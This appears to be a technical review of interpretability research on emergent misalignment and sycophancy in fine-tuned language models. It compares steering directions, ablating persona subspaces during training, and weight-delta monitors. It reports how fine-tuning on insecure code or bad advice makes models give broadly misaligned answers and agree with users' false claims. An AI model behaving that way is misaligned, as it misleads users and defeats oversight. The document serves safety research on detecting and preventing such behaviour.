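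So for an adapter like these, the measured shift is a well-defined direction that one can compare with a probe or a difference in means. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) made this comparison in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* for emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on computer code with hidden security flaws and tested it on questions unrelated to code. Their misalignment direction is the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. The table gives the cosine between this direction and the measured shift.

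| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Cosine with misalignment direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

The cosine rises and falls with the behaviour, and LoRA adapters trained on secure code had cosines of about zero. This supports a connection more strongly than Paul's cosines support independence, but there are three reasons for caution. Drake and Eberstadt extracted the misalignment direction from LoRA models trained on the same insecure code, which favours those models in the comparison. Adapters on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 showed no comparable misalignment at low ranks. Full fine-tuning gave similar negative cosines for insecure and secure code, averaging −0.073 and −0.065 respectively over four seeds.

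Even where the connection is clearest, the misalignment direction has a cosine of only 0.11 with the shift, which accounts for about 1% of the shift's squared length. The same shifts had a cosine of −0.75 to −0.80 with the difference between the instruction-tuned model and its base version, which accounts for 56 to 64% of the squared length. That component was equally strong whether the code was secure or insecure. Fine-tuning therefore changed the hidden states mostly by partly undoing instruction tuning, which had little to do with the behaviour. Someone looking for sycophancy in a measured shift should subtract the shift of a control fine-tune, just as one subtracts the opposite fine-tune in weight space.

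Drake and Eberstadt also compared the weight updates with the misalignment direction. The projection onto it was 3.7 times as large as onto a random direction for LoRA on insecure code, 1.7 times for LoRA on secure code, and about 1.4 times for full fine-tuning on either. Weights and hidden states therefore agree here to some extent. But a random direction in this model's 5,120 dimensions would hold only about 0.02% of an update's energy, so even the largest of these projections accounts for at most about 0.3%.

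Random vectors are also too easy a baseline. Hidden states vary far more along some directions than others, so two directions computed from real data can look similar just because both lean towards high-variance directions. When Drake and Eberstadt extracted misalignment directions from the base and instruction-tuned families, the cosine between the directions was about 0.80. It fell to 0.31 when they rescaled the space so that the hidden states varied equally in every direction. A better baseline for a sycophancy direction would be a direction for an unrelated contrast, such as formal versus informal replies, computed from the same model.

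For sycophancy, the closest evidence is Anthropic's finding that the shift along a persona vector correlates with the trait. That shift measures how far the hidden states move along the vector, but not what fraction of their total shift this is. Fine-tuning could move the hidden states a long way along the sycophancy vector and much further in other directions.

### Different directions with similar effects

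Even a valid comparison can give a low cosine between two directions with much the same effect. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) report an example in an Alignment Forum post. They also studied emergent misalignment, using Qwen2.5-14B and a data set of bad medical advice.

They wanted the simplest adapter that would make the model misaligned, so they trained a single rank-1 adapter on the last MLP matrix of one layer. For an input x it adds

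ΔW·x = (A·x)B

where A is a single row and B a single column. A·x is just a number, so the adapter always writes along B and only the amount changes from token to token. Since this matrix writes into the residual stream, B is directly comparable with hidden states. Soligo and colleagues compared it with the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers at the same layer.

Both vectors make the model misaligned, but their cosine similarity was only 0.04. That is about three times the typical value for random vectors of this dimension, though the two are still about 88 degrees apart. Unlike in Paul's study, the mismatch can't come from wrong coordinates.

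Soligo and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that both vectors contain the same misalignment direction, along with a lot of irrelevant noise. They tested this by removing the difference-in-means component from B at layer 24, and misalignment fell by 30%. This component is 0.16% of B's squared length if the cosine is 0.04, which they give as a general figure and which may differ for this adapter. If the result is reliable, a tiny part of the adapter's write direction accounts for nearly a third of its effect.

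Removing the same direction from the whole hidden state at layer 24 reduced misalignment by 76%, a much larger effect. The model has only one adapter, at layer 24, so everything it computes before that point is exactly what the original chat model would compute for the same text. This removal must therefore also delete something that the chat model itself puts along this direction. The adapter seems to rely on this existing signal, and neither its weights nor a cosine with B would show that.

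The other explanation is that the two vectors are different but later layers turn them into similar changes. For a small change at one layer, the change at a later layer is approximately K times the original, where K is the matrix of derivatives of the later hidden state with respect to the earlier one. Suppose

K = [[1, 1], [0, 0.1]]

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but K turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which have a cosine of 0.995. K nearly erases the difference between them and gives both a first coordinate of 1.

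When Soligo and colleagues steered the chat model with B and with the difference in means separately, the resulting changes in later hidden states had a cosine of 0.42, well above the result for random vectors. They call this initial evidence that the effects converge. The convergence is only partial, since the two changes are 65 degrees apart and either one accounts for about 18% of the other's squared length.

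Wang and colleagues found something similar with the vectors they trained for unnamed functions. An obvious steering vector is the hidden state for the function's real name minus the hidden state for its code name. Both this vector and the ones they trained directly worked well in early layers, but the cosine similarity between the two kinds was very low.

If many directions can produce the same behaviour, training need not find the same one as a probe. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. They trained rank-1 adapters on the last MLP matrix of every layer for 11 tasks, such as answering in C++ or avoiding repetition, and used each adapter's write direction to detect the task's concept. Averaged over tasks and layers, detection accuracy was 70 to 74% in four models, compared with 93 to 97% for directions from dedicated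 probes and 66 to 68% for random directions.

Random directions do better than guessing. On average, a random direction in d dimensions captures 1/d of the squared distance between the two class averages and 1/d of the total variance within the classes. If the classes are far apart compared with that variance, almost any direction will show some of the difference. At the best layer, random directions averaged 87 to 95% accuracy. An accuracy of 90% at one chosen layer is therefore weak evidence that a direction is specifically related to a behaviour.

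Hsu and colleagues may also have tested the wrong half of the adapter. In a rank-1 adapter, A detects and B writes, but they used only the write directions (B) as detectors. Soligo and colleagues tested A in a model with nine rank-1 adapters. A classifier given the nine values of A·x could tell misaligned medical answers from aligned ones with 69% accuracy. Two of the adapters appeared to specialise in medical misalignment and six in misalignment more generally.

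A further experiment by Hsu and colleagues shows how little the write direction may matter. Their steering method adds

(c·h + b)d

to the hidden state h at each layer. The direction d stays fixed, and training adjusts only c and b, which determine how much of d to add for each token. This has nearly the same form as a rank-1 adapter with a frozen write direction. With d taken from a probe, the average success rate over the 11 tasks was 59 to 88%, depending on the model. With a random d it was still 47 to 72%, while adding a random d at a fixed strength managed only 23 to 36%.

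These tasks don't include sycophancy, and random directions failed on some of them, such as producing an overblown style. But on several others, the adapter produced the behaviour by learning only when to write, using a write direction unrelated to the behaviour. A sycophantic adapter could work the same way. Its write directions might then be perpendicular to every sycophancy probe, even though its read directions responded strongly to users who state false claims.

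## Does adding or removing the direction change the behaviour?

Researchers also add or remove a direction to test whether it affects the model's behaviour, which cosines can't show. A direction is sufficient for sycophancy if adding it to a model that corrects users makes the model agree with them. It is necessary if removing it from a sycophantic model stops the agreement. A direction can be sufficient without being necessary if the model stores the same signal twice, as in the sycophancy modes that Jain and colleagues studied.

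### The controls

Almost any large change to the hidden states alters a model's answers, so both tests need a comparison with a random direction of the same size. Genadi and colleagues, for example, drew the entries of their random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the probe direction's entries, so the random vectors were about as long as the probe direction.

Sizes are harder to match when removing a direction than when adding one. A random four-dimensional subspace holds about 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of the squared length of a 5,120-dimensional hidden state. A subspace computed from real hidden states often holds much more, so removing it deletes more of the hidden state than removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

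Both tests also need a check on general ability. Suppose a model agrees 60% of the time when a user suggests a wrong answer to a four-option question. If an intervention damaged the model so badly that it guessed at random, agreement would fall to 25%, which would look like a large improvement unless someone also measured accuracy. Published checks can be limited. For example, Kelkar and colleagues found that two of their role vectors introduced no errors on 16 facts, but they acknowledge that they didn't test general ability.

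*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) proposes a protocol for validating steering claims and reports that neither model yielded a usable linear direction for giving in to a user's objections.

### Steering sycophancy through the weights

Fierro and Roger steer a model by adding a multiple α of their contrastive direction w to the model's weights θ, where w is the weights of the sycophantic fine-tune minus those of its opposite. A negative α should make the model less sycophantic. They tested this on sycophancy data that differed more from the simple training questions than the data in earlier evaluations of activation steering. Activation steering with persona vectors was surprisingly weak on this data. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. They report that weight steering could generally change behaviour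 more than activation steering before the model's general ability declined.

They also tested sycophancy that a model picks up while learning a task. They fine-tuned a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always suggested the correct answer, so the model could succeed by either calculating or copying the user. In the test problems, the user was always wrong. Steering against sycophancy partly reversed the effect of this training, and weight steering again did better than activation steering.

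Results for other behaviours were similar. After training a model never to refuse school maths problems, Fierro and Roger tested it on harmful questions written in the same style. Weight steering towards refusal worked, while activation steering based on the same refusal data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the training data also generalised surprisingly well.

The difference may arise because a weight change's effect can depend on the input. Activation steering adds the same vector αu to every token it affects, while a rank-1 weight change adds α(v·x)u, where x is the input. If v detects a user's false claim, weight steering can change the response to that claim and leave other text mostly alone. Hsu and colleagues' finding that learning when to add a vector made even random vectors much more effective fits this explanation. Fierro and Roger's comparison doesn't test it. They also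 compared weight steering with only one kind of activation steering, and measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

Subtracting w is also different from removing a direction. Since w = τ₊ − τ₋, subtracting it gives

θ − αw = θ − ατ₊ + ατ₋

The last term adds the weight delta of the model trained to avoid sycophancy. Adding it might reduce sycophancy by making the model more likely to correct users, without removing whatever made it sycophantic. So these experiments show that w can control sycophancy, but not that the model's sycophancy depends on w.

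### Detecting a trait from the weights

The same kind of direction can serve as a monitor. Fierro and Roger computed the cosine between a fine-tune's weight delta and an "evil" weight direction. With a few exceptions, the cosine predicted which deltas came from data that cause emergent misalignment. This method doesn't require finding a prompt on which the model misbehaves, which is useful if the bad behaviour appears only in rare situations. It worked better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

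These results are preliminary and concern emergent misalignment, not sycophancy. Fierro and Roger question how useful a single, possibly unreliable number would be. They also note that the direction may capture only the kinds of misalignment people already recognise, and would miss misalignment that arises from a model's reasoning while it answers.

In an online discussion, one reader suggested turning the direction into a probe for individual inputs, but the reply was that the gradient from a single example or training step might be too noisy. In a quick experiment on a small Qwen model, weights trained on the same batch for different numbers of steps had cosine similarities that were high for their dimension but lower than expected. This is a problem for the proposal because a probe based on one step needs that step to point in roughly the same direction as longer training.

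Another reader reported a rough replication on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, where the effect rose steadily with steering strength and the text stayed coherent over a wide range of strengths. An informal comparison in the same discussion was less favourable. It aimed to reduce a model's emphasis on authority without changing its emphasis on harm to others.

| Method | Change in authority (intended) | Change in care (unintended) |
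|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −2.98 | −1.64 |
| Adding the difference in means | −1.93 | −1.72 |
| Weight steering | −0.89 | −0.49 |

Weight steering had a smaller effect than prompting or the difference in means. Its side effect was 55% as large as its intended effect, the same ratio as for prompting and well below the 89% for the difference in means. However, the comparison used a different rule to set the strength of weight steering, and its author expected a larger effect after recalibration, so the table doesn't compare the methods at equal levels of side effects.

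### Removing a subspace during fine-tuning

The most thorough test of necessity is in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any misalignment training, on the same answers under two system prompts, one describing a dangerously reckless writer and the other a careful one. Because the answers were identical, the difference between the hidden states had to come from the description of the writer. SVD of these differences gave a subspace of at most four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

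During fine-tuning on bad advice, he removed this subspace from the hidden states of every token:

h(new) = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. He stopped removing it before testing, so the results measure what the weights had learned. The table gives the share of answers to questions outside the training topic that were both coherent and misaligned.

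| Intervention | Misaligned | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove subspace from hidden states during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace, 27.7% with no removal |
| Remove it from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no filter |
| Keep only that part of the weight gradient | 11.5% | 26.7% with no filter |
| Remove it from hidden states after fine-tuning, during generation | 17.7% | 28.2% with a random subspace, 27.9% with no removal |
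| Add its leading direction to the original model | 45.4% | 0.0% with a random direction |

The 0.0% comes from 2,100 answers across three training seeds. After a second pass through the data, the rate was 0.02%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The rate was also zero when the training data were reckless advice about extreme sports. The subspace partly overlaps with a direction for the model's usual assistant persona, but the rate stayed at zero when Nadaf removed only the part of the subspace outside that overlap.

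The last row tests whether adding the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. The 45.4% came from adding a vector 30% as long as a typical hidden state at each of the three layers. When the vector was 50% as long, the measured rate dropped to about 5% because fewer than one answer in twenty was still coherent, though 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned. Without the coherence check, the drop could have been mistaken for evidence that the longer vector made the model safer.

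Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. So the subspace seems to matter more while the model is learning the behaviour than afterwards, although Nadaf notes that the later removal may be a weaker operation.

### Why filtering the gradient did nothing

Removing the subspace from the hidden states at the chosen layers deletes everything in it, whichever earlier matrix produced it. Filtering the gradient only stops training from making the trained matrices write to the subspace directly. Training can still make them write something else that later layers convert into the same signal.

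For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, p and q. The model gives bad advice whenever p reaches 1, and an existing layer adds 2q to p. A filter stops fine-tuning from writing to p, so a matrix before that layer learns to write 0.5 to q instead. The existing layer then raises p to 1, and the model gives bad advice even though the filter worked perfectly. Setting p to zero after that layer blocks both direct writes to p and the route through q. It also blocks the gradient that would have trained the earlier matrix to use q, because changing q no longer affects the output.

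The run that kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace supports this explanation, because it produced 11.5% misaligned answers, while the original model gave none in Nadaf's tests on the standard questions. Nadaf describes the 11.5% as a reduction from 26.7%, but it also shows that writing only along the subspace was enough to produce substantial misalignment. If the explanation is right, direct writing is partly sufficient for misalignment but not necessary. He reports no run that restricted the gradient to a random subspace, so the 11.5% might not depend on these particular directions.

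The experiments on hidden states also trained adapters on seven types of matrix, while those on gradients trained only the two types that write into the residual stream. Each set of experiments has its own control, but the difference between 0.0% and 26.6% can't be attributed solely to where the operation was applied.

### What the failed weight edits show

Nadaf also tried three edits to the weights after training. He measured each edit by the probabilities the model assigned to prepared good and bad answers, and didn't generate any text with the edited models.

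In one edit, he tried to remove a general tendency towards misalignment while preserving the ability to portray a bad character. The edit reduced the ability about twice as much as the tendency, though the difference was within the uncertainty. In another, he deleted the part of each fine-tune's weight delta that writes along the subspace. This part made up only 0.3% of the delta, and deleting it didn't selectively reduce misalignment. If the 0.3% refers to squared entries, it is close to what a random subspace would hold, since the three layers together give at most 12 of 5,120 dimensions, or 0.23%. The deleted part apparently didn't matter here, though a tiny component can, as in the rank-1 adapter of Soligo, Turner and colleagues.

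For the remaining edit, he stopped six matrices of the original model from writing along the subspace, then added the leading direction back to the hidden states. The edited and unedited models became more likely to give bad answers at the same dose. When he extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the one he had removed.

Nadaf takes this as evidence that the edit suppressed the tendency without removing it. However, the edit changed only matrices that write the direction, and adding the direction by hand bypasses them. The edit did not change the later layers that respond to the direction, so the same dose should still work. The re-extraction is also unsurprising, because matrices in the other 45 layers can still write along the subspace. These results show that the edit was too narrow, but they give little evidence about whether a better choice of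 weights would work.

### Did the model still learn its task?

Fine-tuning was supposed to teach the model to give reckless financial advice. The model gave such advice in 90% of the scored answers after ordinary fine-tuning, but in none after training with the subspace removed. Removing the subspace may therefore have prevented the model from learning to give bad advice at all, leaving nothing to generalise. This seems quite plausible, because Nadaf found the subspace by contrasting reckless writers with careful ones.

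This is hard to resolve because the same alignment score determines both whether an answer about finance counts as reckless and whether an answer on another topic counts as misaligned, so anything that raises the score everywhere lowers both rates. A model trained on harmless data fully retained its task under the same intervention, but the flawed measure guarantees that result too. Nadaf, the only author, didn't test the model's general ability, and all the results come from one model. The random control was a single subspace that probably held much less of the hidden states than the one he removed.

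Drake and Eberstadt removed one misalignment direction from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B while training a LoRA adapter on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, close to the 10.4% with the random direction removed, so the narrow behaviour mostly remained. They used only one training seed.

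Their tests on finished models were also positive but weaker. When a misalignment direction was added to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing it at every layer reduced misalignment to 3.1% but also made the answers somewhat less coherent.

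### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced this operation before either study, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They look for candidate directions with PCA or sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Someone then interprets the candidates and chooses which to remove during fine-tuning. As in Nadaf's experiment, the finished model runs without the intervention.

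According to Drake and Eberstadt, removing PCA directions in this way reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Their method finds the directions by comparing the starting model with a fully fine-tuned, misaligned version of it, whereas Nadaf used only the starting model.

The human selection step matters. Nadaf reports that when Casademunt and colleagues removed the leading principal components without interpreting them, the misalignment disappeared but so did the intended task. This closely resembles Nadaf's own result and suggests that his subspace may contain too much. Casademunt and colleagues also found that adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked as well, so their method is mainly useful when the data can't be changed.

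### Why pushing away can backfire

Removing a direction during training is different from pushing the model away from it. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a misalignment direction from the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter model during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Once training ended and the subtraction stopped, 49.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 24.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. This increase appeared with all three seeds. Subtracting random directions of the same length gave 15.5 to 19.4%.

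They suggest that the model learned to compensate for the subtraction. Suppose the training data favour a coordinate of 1 along the direction, and the model's own contribution starts at 0. If the researcher subtracts 4, the model has to contribute 5 to reach 1, and it still contributes 5 after the subtraction stops. Preventive steering instead adds 1 during training, so the model has nothing to learn. Projection keeps the coordinate at 0 whatever the model contributes, so changing that contribution would not reduce the loss.

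In these studies, projection reduced misalignment while subtraction increased it. Nadaf argues that the choice of operation explains this difference. But Drake and Eberstadt projected out the direction for bad medical advice after training and in a 32-billion-parameter model, so the studies also differ in timing and model size.

Other attempts to discourage a direction during training have also failed. Nadaf cites an experiment in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* in which penalizing movement along a trait direction led the model to represent the trait along other directions. A penalty raises the training loss when the model uses the direction, but unlike projection it doesn't remove the signal from the hidden states. It's still unclear why the model didn't also switch to other directions under his projection. The subspace may have covered them, or the model may have failed to learn the bad advice.

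### Can weight steering work if weight edits fail?

Fierro and Roger changed behaviour by adding a direction to the weights, while all three of Nadaf's edits to finished weights failed. Fierro and Roger mostly studied different behaviours from Nadaf, but this probably isn't the main reason their results differ. Fierro and Roger also steered models towards and away from "evil" answers, and could use their evil direction to identify fine-tunes that cause emergent misalignment.

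The operations differ more. Nadaf deleted only a small component, so any other route to the behaviour remained. Fierro and Roger added a change, including the delta of a model trained to do the opposite, at whatever strength worked best. Such a change can outweigh several routes without removing any.

The directions also came from different sources. Nadaf took a direction from the hidden states and assumed that the matching weight change writes along it. Fierro and Roger took theirs from completed fine-tunes, so it includes changes to both what each matrix reads and what it writes, wherever training made them. If a fine-tune causes misalignment indirectly, its weight delta would include the changes responsible, but a hidden-state direction might not reflect them.

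One of Nadaf's own experiments gives some support to this explanation. He built an eight-dimensional subspace from the write directions of three misaligned fine-tunes, then prevented a new fine-tune from writing along it. His probability measure of misalignment fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace of the same size. Directions taken from actual weight deltas therefore had some effect, while those taken from hidden states had none. But misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model also lost much of its ability to portray a bad character on request.

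## Is the subspace the same in every training run?

In Nadaf's experiment, write directions from three misaligned fine-tunes had some effect on a new fine-tune, so separate runs seem to have something in common. How much they share depends on whether they differ only in seed or also in learning rate, loss function or training data. If a sycophancy direction disappears when the seed changes, it can't help anyone recognise sycophancy in a new model.

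### Two LoRA seeds

Nikolich and colleagues found that the deltas from two seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.36, even though their top write directions agreed at 0.99. LoRA's initialisation explains most of this pattern.

Take one matrix W that reads inputs with k entries, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. For ΔW = BA, the gradients of the two factors are

gradient for B = GAᵀ
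gradient for A = BᵀG

B starts at zero, so the second gradient is zero at first and only B moves. Now assume that A barely moves afterwards either, that training takes plain gradient steps, and that G stays roughly constant. B then becomes a multiple of −GAᵀ, which gives

ΔW ∝ −GAᵀA

The r rows of A are random vectors of similar length, and in a large space they are nearly perpendicular. So AᵀA is close to a constant times P, the projection onto the r directions that A happens to contain:

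ΔW ∝ −GP

Two seeds share G but have different projections, P₁ and P₂. A random projection onto r of k directions keeps r/k of the squared length on average, so each update has a squared length of about (r/k)‖G‖². The inner product of the two updates averages (r/k)²‖G‖², because each projection contributes its own factor of r/k. Dividing the second by the first gives

expected cosine ≈ r/k

Nikolich and colleagues used rank 32, and the query, key and value matrices of Qwen3-4B take 2,560 numbers as input, so the expected cosine is about 0.013.

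The write direction, by contrast, is the same for every seed if one part dominates the gradient. In that case G = uvᵀ and GP = u(Pv)ᵀ, so the write direction is always u, but the read direction is Pv, which changes with the seed. The cosine between Pv and v is only √(r/k), or 0.11, so each seed's read direction is nearly perpendicular even to the gradient's own read direction, v.

For example, let v = (1, 0), and let A be the single row (0.6, 0.8) for one seed and (0.6, −0.8) for the other. Ignoring the sign and the step size, the updates are u(0.36, 0.48) and u(0.36, −0.48). Their cosine is −0.28, yet both add 0.36u for the input (1, 0). For the input (0, 1), one adds 0.48u and the other subtracts it. Two adapters can therefore look unrelated and still produce the same behaviour, as long as real inputs have a large enough component along v. Real inputs plausibly do, because the gradient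 is a sum over training examples, and the read direction of each term is the input itself.

The measured cosines are well above 0.013, so at least one assumption fails, most probably the assumption that A stays fixed. Once B has a component along u, the gradient BᵀG adds a multiple of v to every row of A, and both seeds share v. If each seed's read direction has a cosine of c with v and the rest is unrelated, the two read directions have a cosine of c² with each other. A cosine of 0.07 between seeds then corresponds to c = 0.26, and 0.36 corresponds to c = 0.6. A higher learning rate moves A further, which is consistent with the seeds agreeing more at higher learning rates.

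The pattern also holds for the first step of Adam, the optimiser most developers use instead of plain gradient steps. Adam rescales the step for each weight, and its first step keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. In the one-part case, this replaces u with the signs of its entries, which are still the same for every seed, and multiplies the expected cosine by 2/π.

Averaging over seeds brings out the shared part. If the deltas have equal length and any two have a cosine of ρ, the average of n deltas has a cosine with the shared part of

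√(ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n))

For ρ = 0.36, five seeds raise this from 0.6 to 0.86. For ρ = 0.07, reaching 0.89 takes about 50 seeds. Comparing write directions takes much less compute and is probably the better choice for a few sycophantic adapters.

### Different weights, similar predictions

The most detailed comparison of LoRA seeds comes from neuroscience. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes text, video and audio, to predict brain scans of four people watching television and films. They trained the same set-up with 15 seeds and compared all 105 pairs. The table shows the average agreement between two seeds, measured by correlation for the last value and by cosine for the others.

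| What they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Weight deltas | 0.026 |
| Change in one module's output, on real inputs | 0.151 |
| Change in hidden states after 1 layer | 0.355 |
| Change in hidden states after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| Change in hidden states at layer 32, the last with an adapter | 0.860 |
| Change in the predicted brain responses | 0.934 |

These adapters had rank 16, and most of the matrices take 2,048 inputs, so r/k is about 0.008, roughly a third of the measured 0.026. Ying and colleagues also attribute the low cosine to the random A. The largest singular value of the updates was 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the original matrix, so the updates weren't tiny.

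The differences between seeds don't average out with depth as independent noise would, and some of them probably persist from layer to layer. Suppose every layer added the same shared signal plus fresh, independent noise. After one layer, the ratio of shared to seed-specific squared length is 0.355/0.645 = 0.55. After n layers, it would be n times as large, because the signal's length grows with n and the noise's only with √n. Eight layers would give a ratio of 8 × 0.55 = 4.4, and a cosine of 4.4/5.4 = 0.81. Ying and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, which predicted cosines of 0.82 to 0.87 by layer 8, but the measured values were 0.43 to 0.54.

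The high agreement at the end is partly expected, because all 15 runs learned to predict the same brain responses. However, the part of a prediction specific to one seed had a correlation of only −0.003 with the real responses, so it carried no useful information. The adapters were also nearly interchangeable. Combining one seed's adapter with another seed's final prediction layer lowered the score by 0.0012 or 0.0024, depending on how Ying and colleagues fitted that layer. They describe both losses as within the variation between seeds, although elsewhere they treat differences above 0.00077 as detectable. Even so, the larger loss is only 7% of the adapter's 0.0356 gain.

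They conclude that adapters should be compared by activations rather than weights. This holds for the cosine between full deltas but not in general, since the write directions of Nikolich and colleagues' adapters agreed almost perfectly.

It is also unclear whether the result extends to side effects of training. The loss directly rewarded accurate brain predictions, so every seed had to learn them. If a model becomes sycophantic while learning something else, two seeds could fit the training data equally well but differ in how often they agree with mistaken users. Hunter notes in a LessWrong draft about emergent misalignment that the researchers who discovered the effect saw it vary substantially even between training runs.

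### Two runs of full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning has no random A, so a new seed should change the update less. Altaf tested this on the two small models described earlier by comparing the top 16 write directions of each matrix's update. The table shows the average subspace overlap.

| Updates compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, different seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
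| Two of instructions, Wikipedia and code | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Wikipedia and scrambled Wikipedia | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Instructions and scrambled Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Instructions and random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Even the repeated runs overlap only partly. Two subspaces would have an overlap of 0.32 if they shared about five of their 16 directions and the rest were perpendicular. The repeated runs changed both the seed and the sample of examples, so these values probably understate how much of the subspace recurs when only the seed changes.

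Nearly equal singular values may lower the overlap further. Consider a symmetric matrix with strengths 1 and 0.98 along two perpendicular directions. Adding off-diagonal entries of 0.01 rotates the leading direction by 22.5 degrees. With strengths of 1 and 0.5, the same addition rotates it by about one degree. Full fine-tuning updates have a long tail of similar singular values, so a small change can easily move a direction into or out of the top 16. The average overlap across 16 directions could therefore be low even if the first direction barely changes.

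The overlap between fine-tunes on different kinds of data matters just as much for finding a behaviour. On Qwen, fine-tunes on instructions, Wikipedia and code overlap about 70% as much as repeated runs on the same kind of data, so most of what recurs there has little to do with what the data teach. On SmolLM2 the figure is closer to 30%. Some of the recurrence may also come from vocabulary. On SmolLM2, a fine-tune on Wikipedia overlaps more with one on scrambled Wikipedia text, which keeps little besides the words, than with one on Python code. An overlap of 0.3 between two sycophantic fine-tunes therefore means little without the overlap between a sycophantic fine-tune and an ordinary one for comparison.

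### Same subspace, no preference learned

Altaf's experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives a clearer reason for caution, because the subspace recurred almost as well when there was no consistent preference to learn. The real run had an overlap of 0.27 with a control in which half of the labels were swapped, while two real runs with different seeds and samples had an overlap of 0.28.

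The control keeps half of its pairs unswapped, which Altaf notes as a limitation. It need not make the two updates alike, though. Let U be the summed gradient from the unswapped pairs, and let S be the summed gradient from the other pairs with their original labels. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair equal weight, so the real run follows U + S and the control follows U − S. The inner product of these is

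‖U‖² − ‖S‖²

which is close to zero when the two halves of the data are similar. The first steps of the two runs are then nearly perpendicular as vectors.

Two weight updates with a cosine of 0 can still have the same write subspace. Suppose a and b are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are c and d. The updates acᵀ + bdᵀ and acᵀ − bdᵀ both write to the plane spanned by a and b, so their overlap is 1, but their cosine is 0. Overlap depends on which directions an update writes along, but not on the sign of the change along them. Flipping the sign of every entry in a small update would roughly reverse its effect, yet the overlap between the original and reversed updates would be exactly 1.

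For sycophancy, this means a model trained to agree with users and one trained to correct them could have identical subspaces, so any test of recurrence needs a measure that keeps the sign. The cosine between complete weight deltas would work for full fine-tuning, but LoRA's randomly initialised A matrix makes that cosine small, so the average shift in hidden states along a fixed direction is more practical for LoRA.

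The two real runs also learned the preference to different degrees. The model from the second run ranked the better answer higher in 74% of held-out pairs, compared with 65% for the first.

### Changing the loss or the learning rate

Nikolich and colleagues also compared training methods on one set of maths solutions, which a larger model had written. All these runs used the same seed, so they started with the same A. The methods differ in how they treat the solutions:

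- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates all the solutions. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) imitates only the correct ones, and RIFT weights them by reward.
- Offline GRPO compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem.
- Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model already gives it.
- DPO learns from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

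The first column of the table gives the cosine between each method's full delta and the SFT delta. The other two columns compare the top singular directions of each method's delta with those of the group formed by SFT, RFT and RIFT.

| Method | Full delta | Top write direction | Top read direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT and RIFT | 0.97–0.98 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Offline GRPO | 0.74 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.99–1.00 |
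| DFT | 0.57 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.66–0.70 |

Changing the seed therefore altered the full delta more than switching from SFT to most of these methods did. Nikolich and colleagues observe that all the methods except DPO read from nearly the same input subspace. But much of this overlap comes from the shared seed, because adapters that start with the same A can read only from its 32 directions until training changes A. The write directions are better evidence because A doesn't restrict them.

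The DPO run differs from the others in more than its loss. It used a learning rate ten times smaller and about 1,800 pairs, compared with 75,000 solutions for the other methods. Changing the learning rate by a factor of ten lowers the cosine to about 0.55 with the same loss. The learning rate alone can't explain a cosine of 0.06, but the smaller data set might contribute.

Learning rate also matters when comparing sycophantic fine-tunes. The tenfold increase in learning rate made the delta only about three times as long, and it also changed the delta's direction. Two developers who used the same data and seed but different learning rates could get deltas that share only about 30% of their squared length.

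Online GRPO, in which the model learns from its own new solutions instead of a fixed set, differed even more. Its delta had a cosine of 0.025 with the SFT delta. The delta from DAPO, another online method, had a cosine of −0.16 with the online GRPO delta, so even these two similar methods did not share a direction. Nikolich and colleagues attribute the difference from SFT mainly to the model learning from its own solutions.

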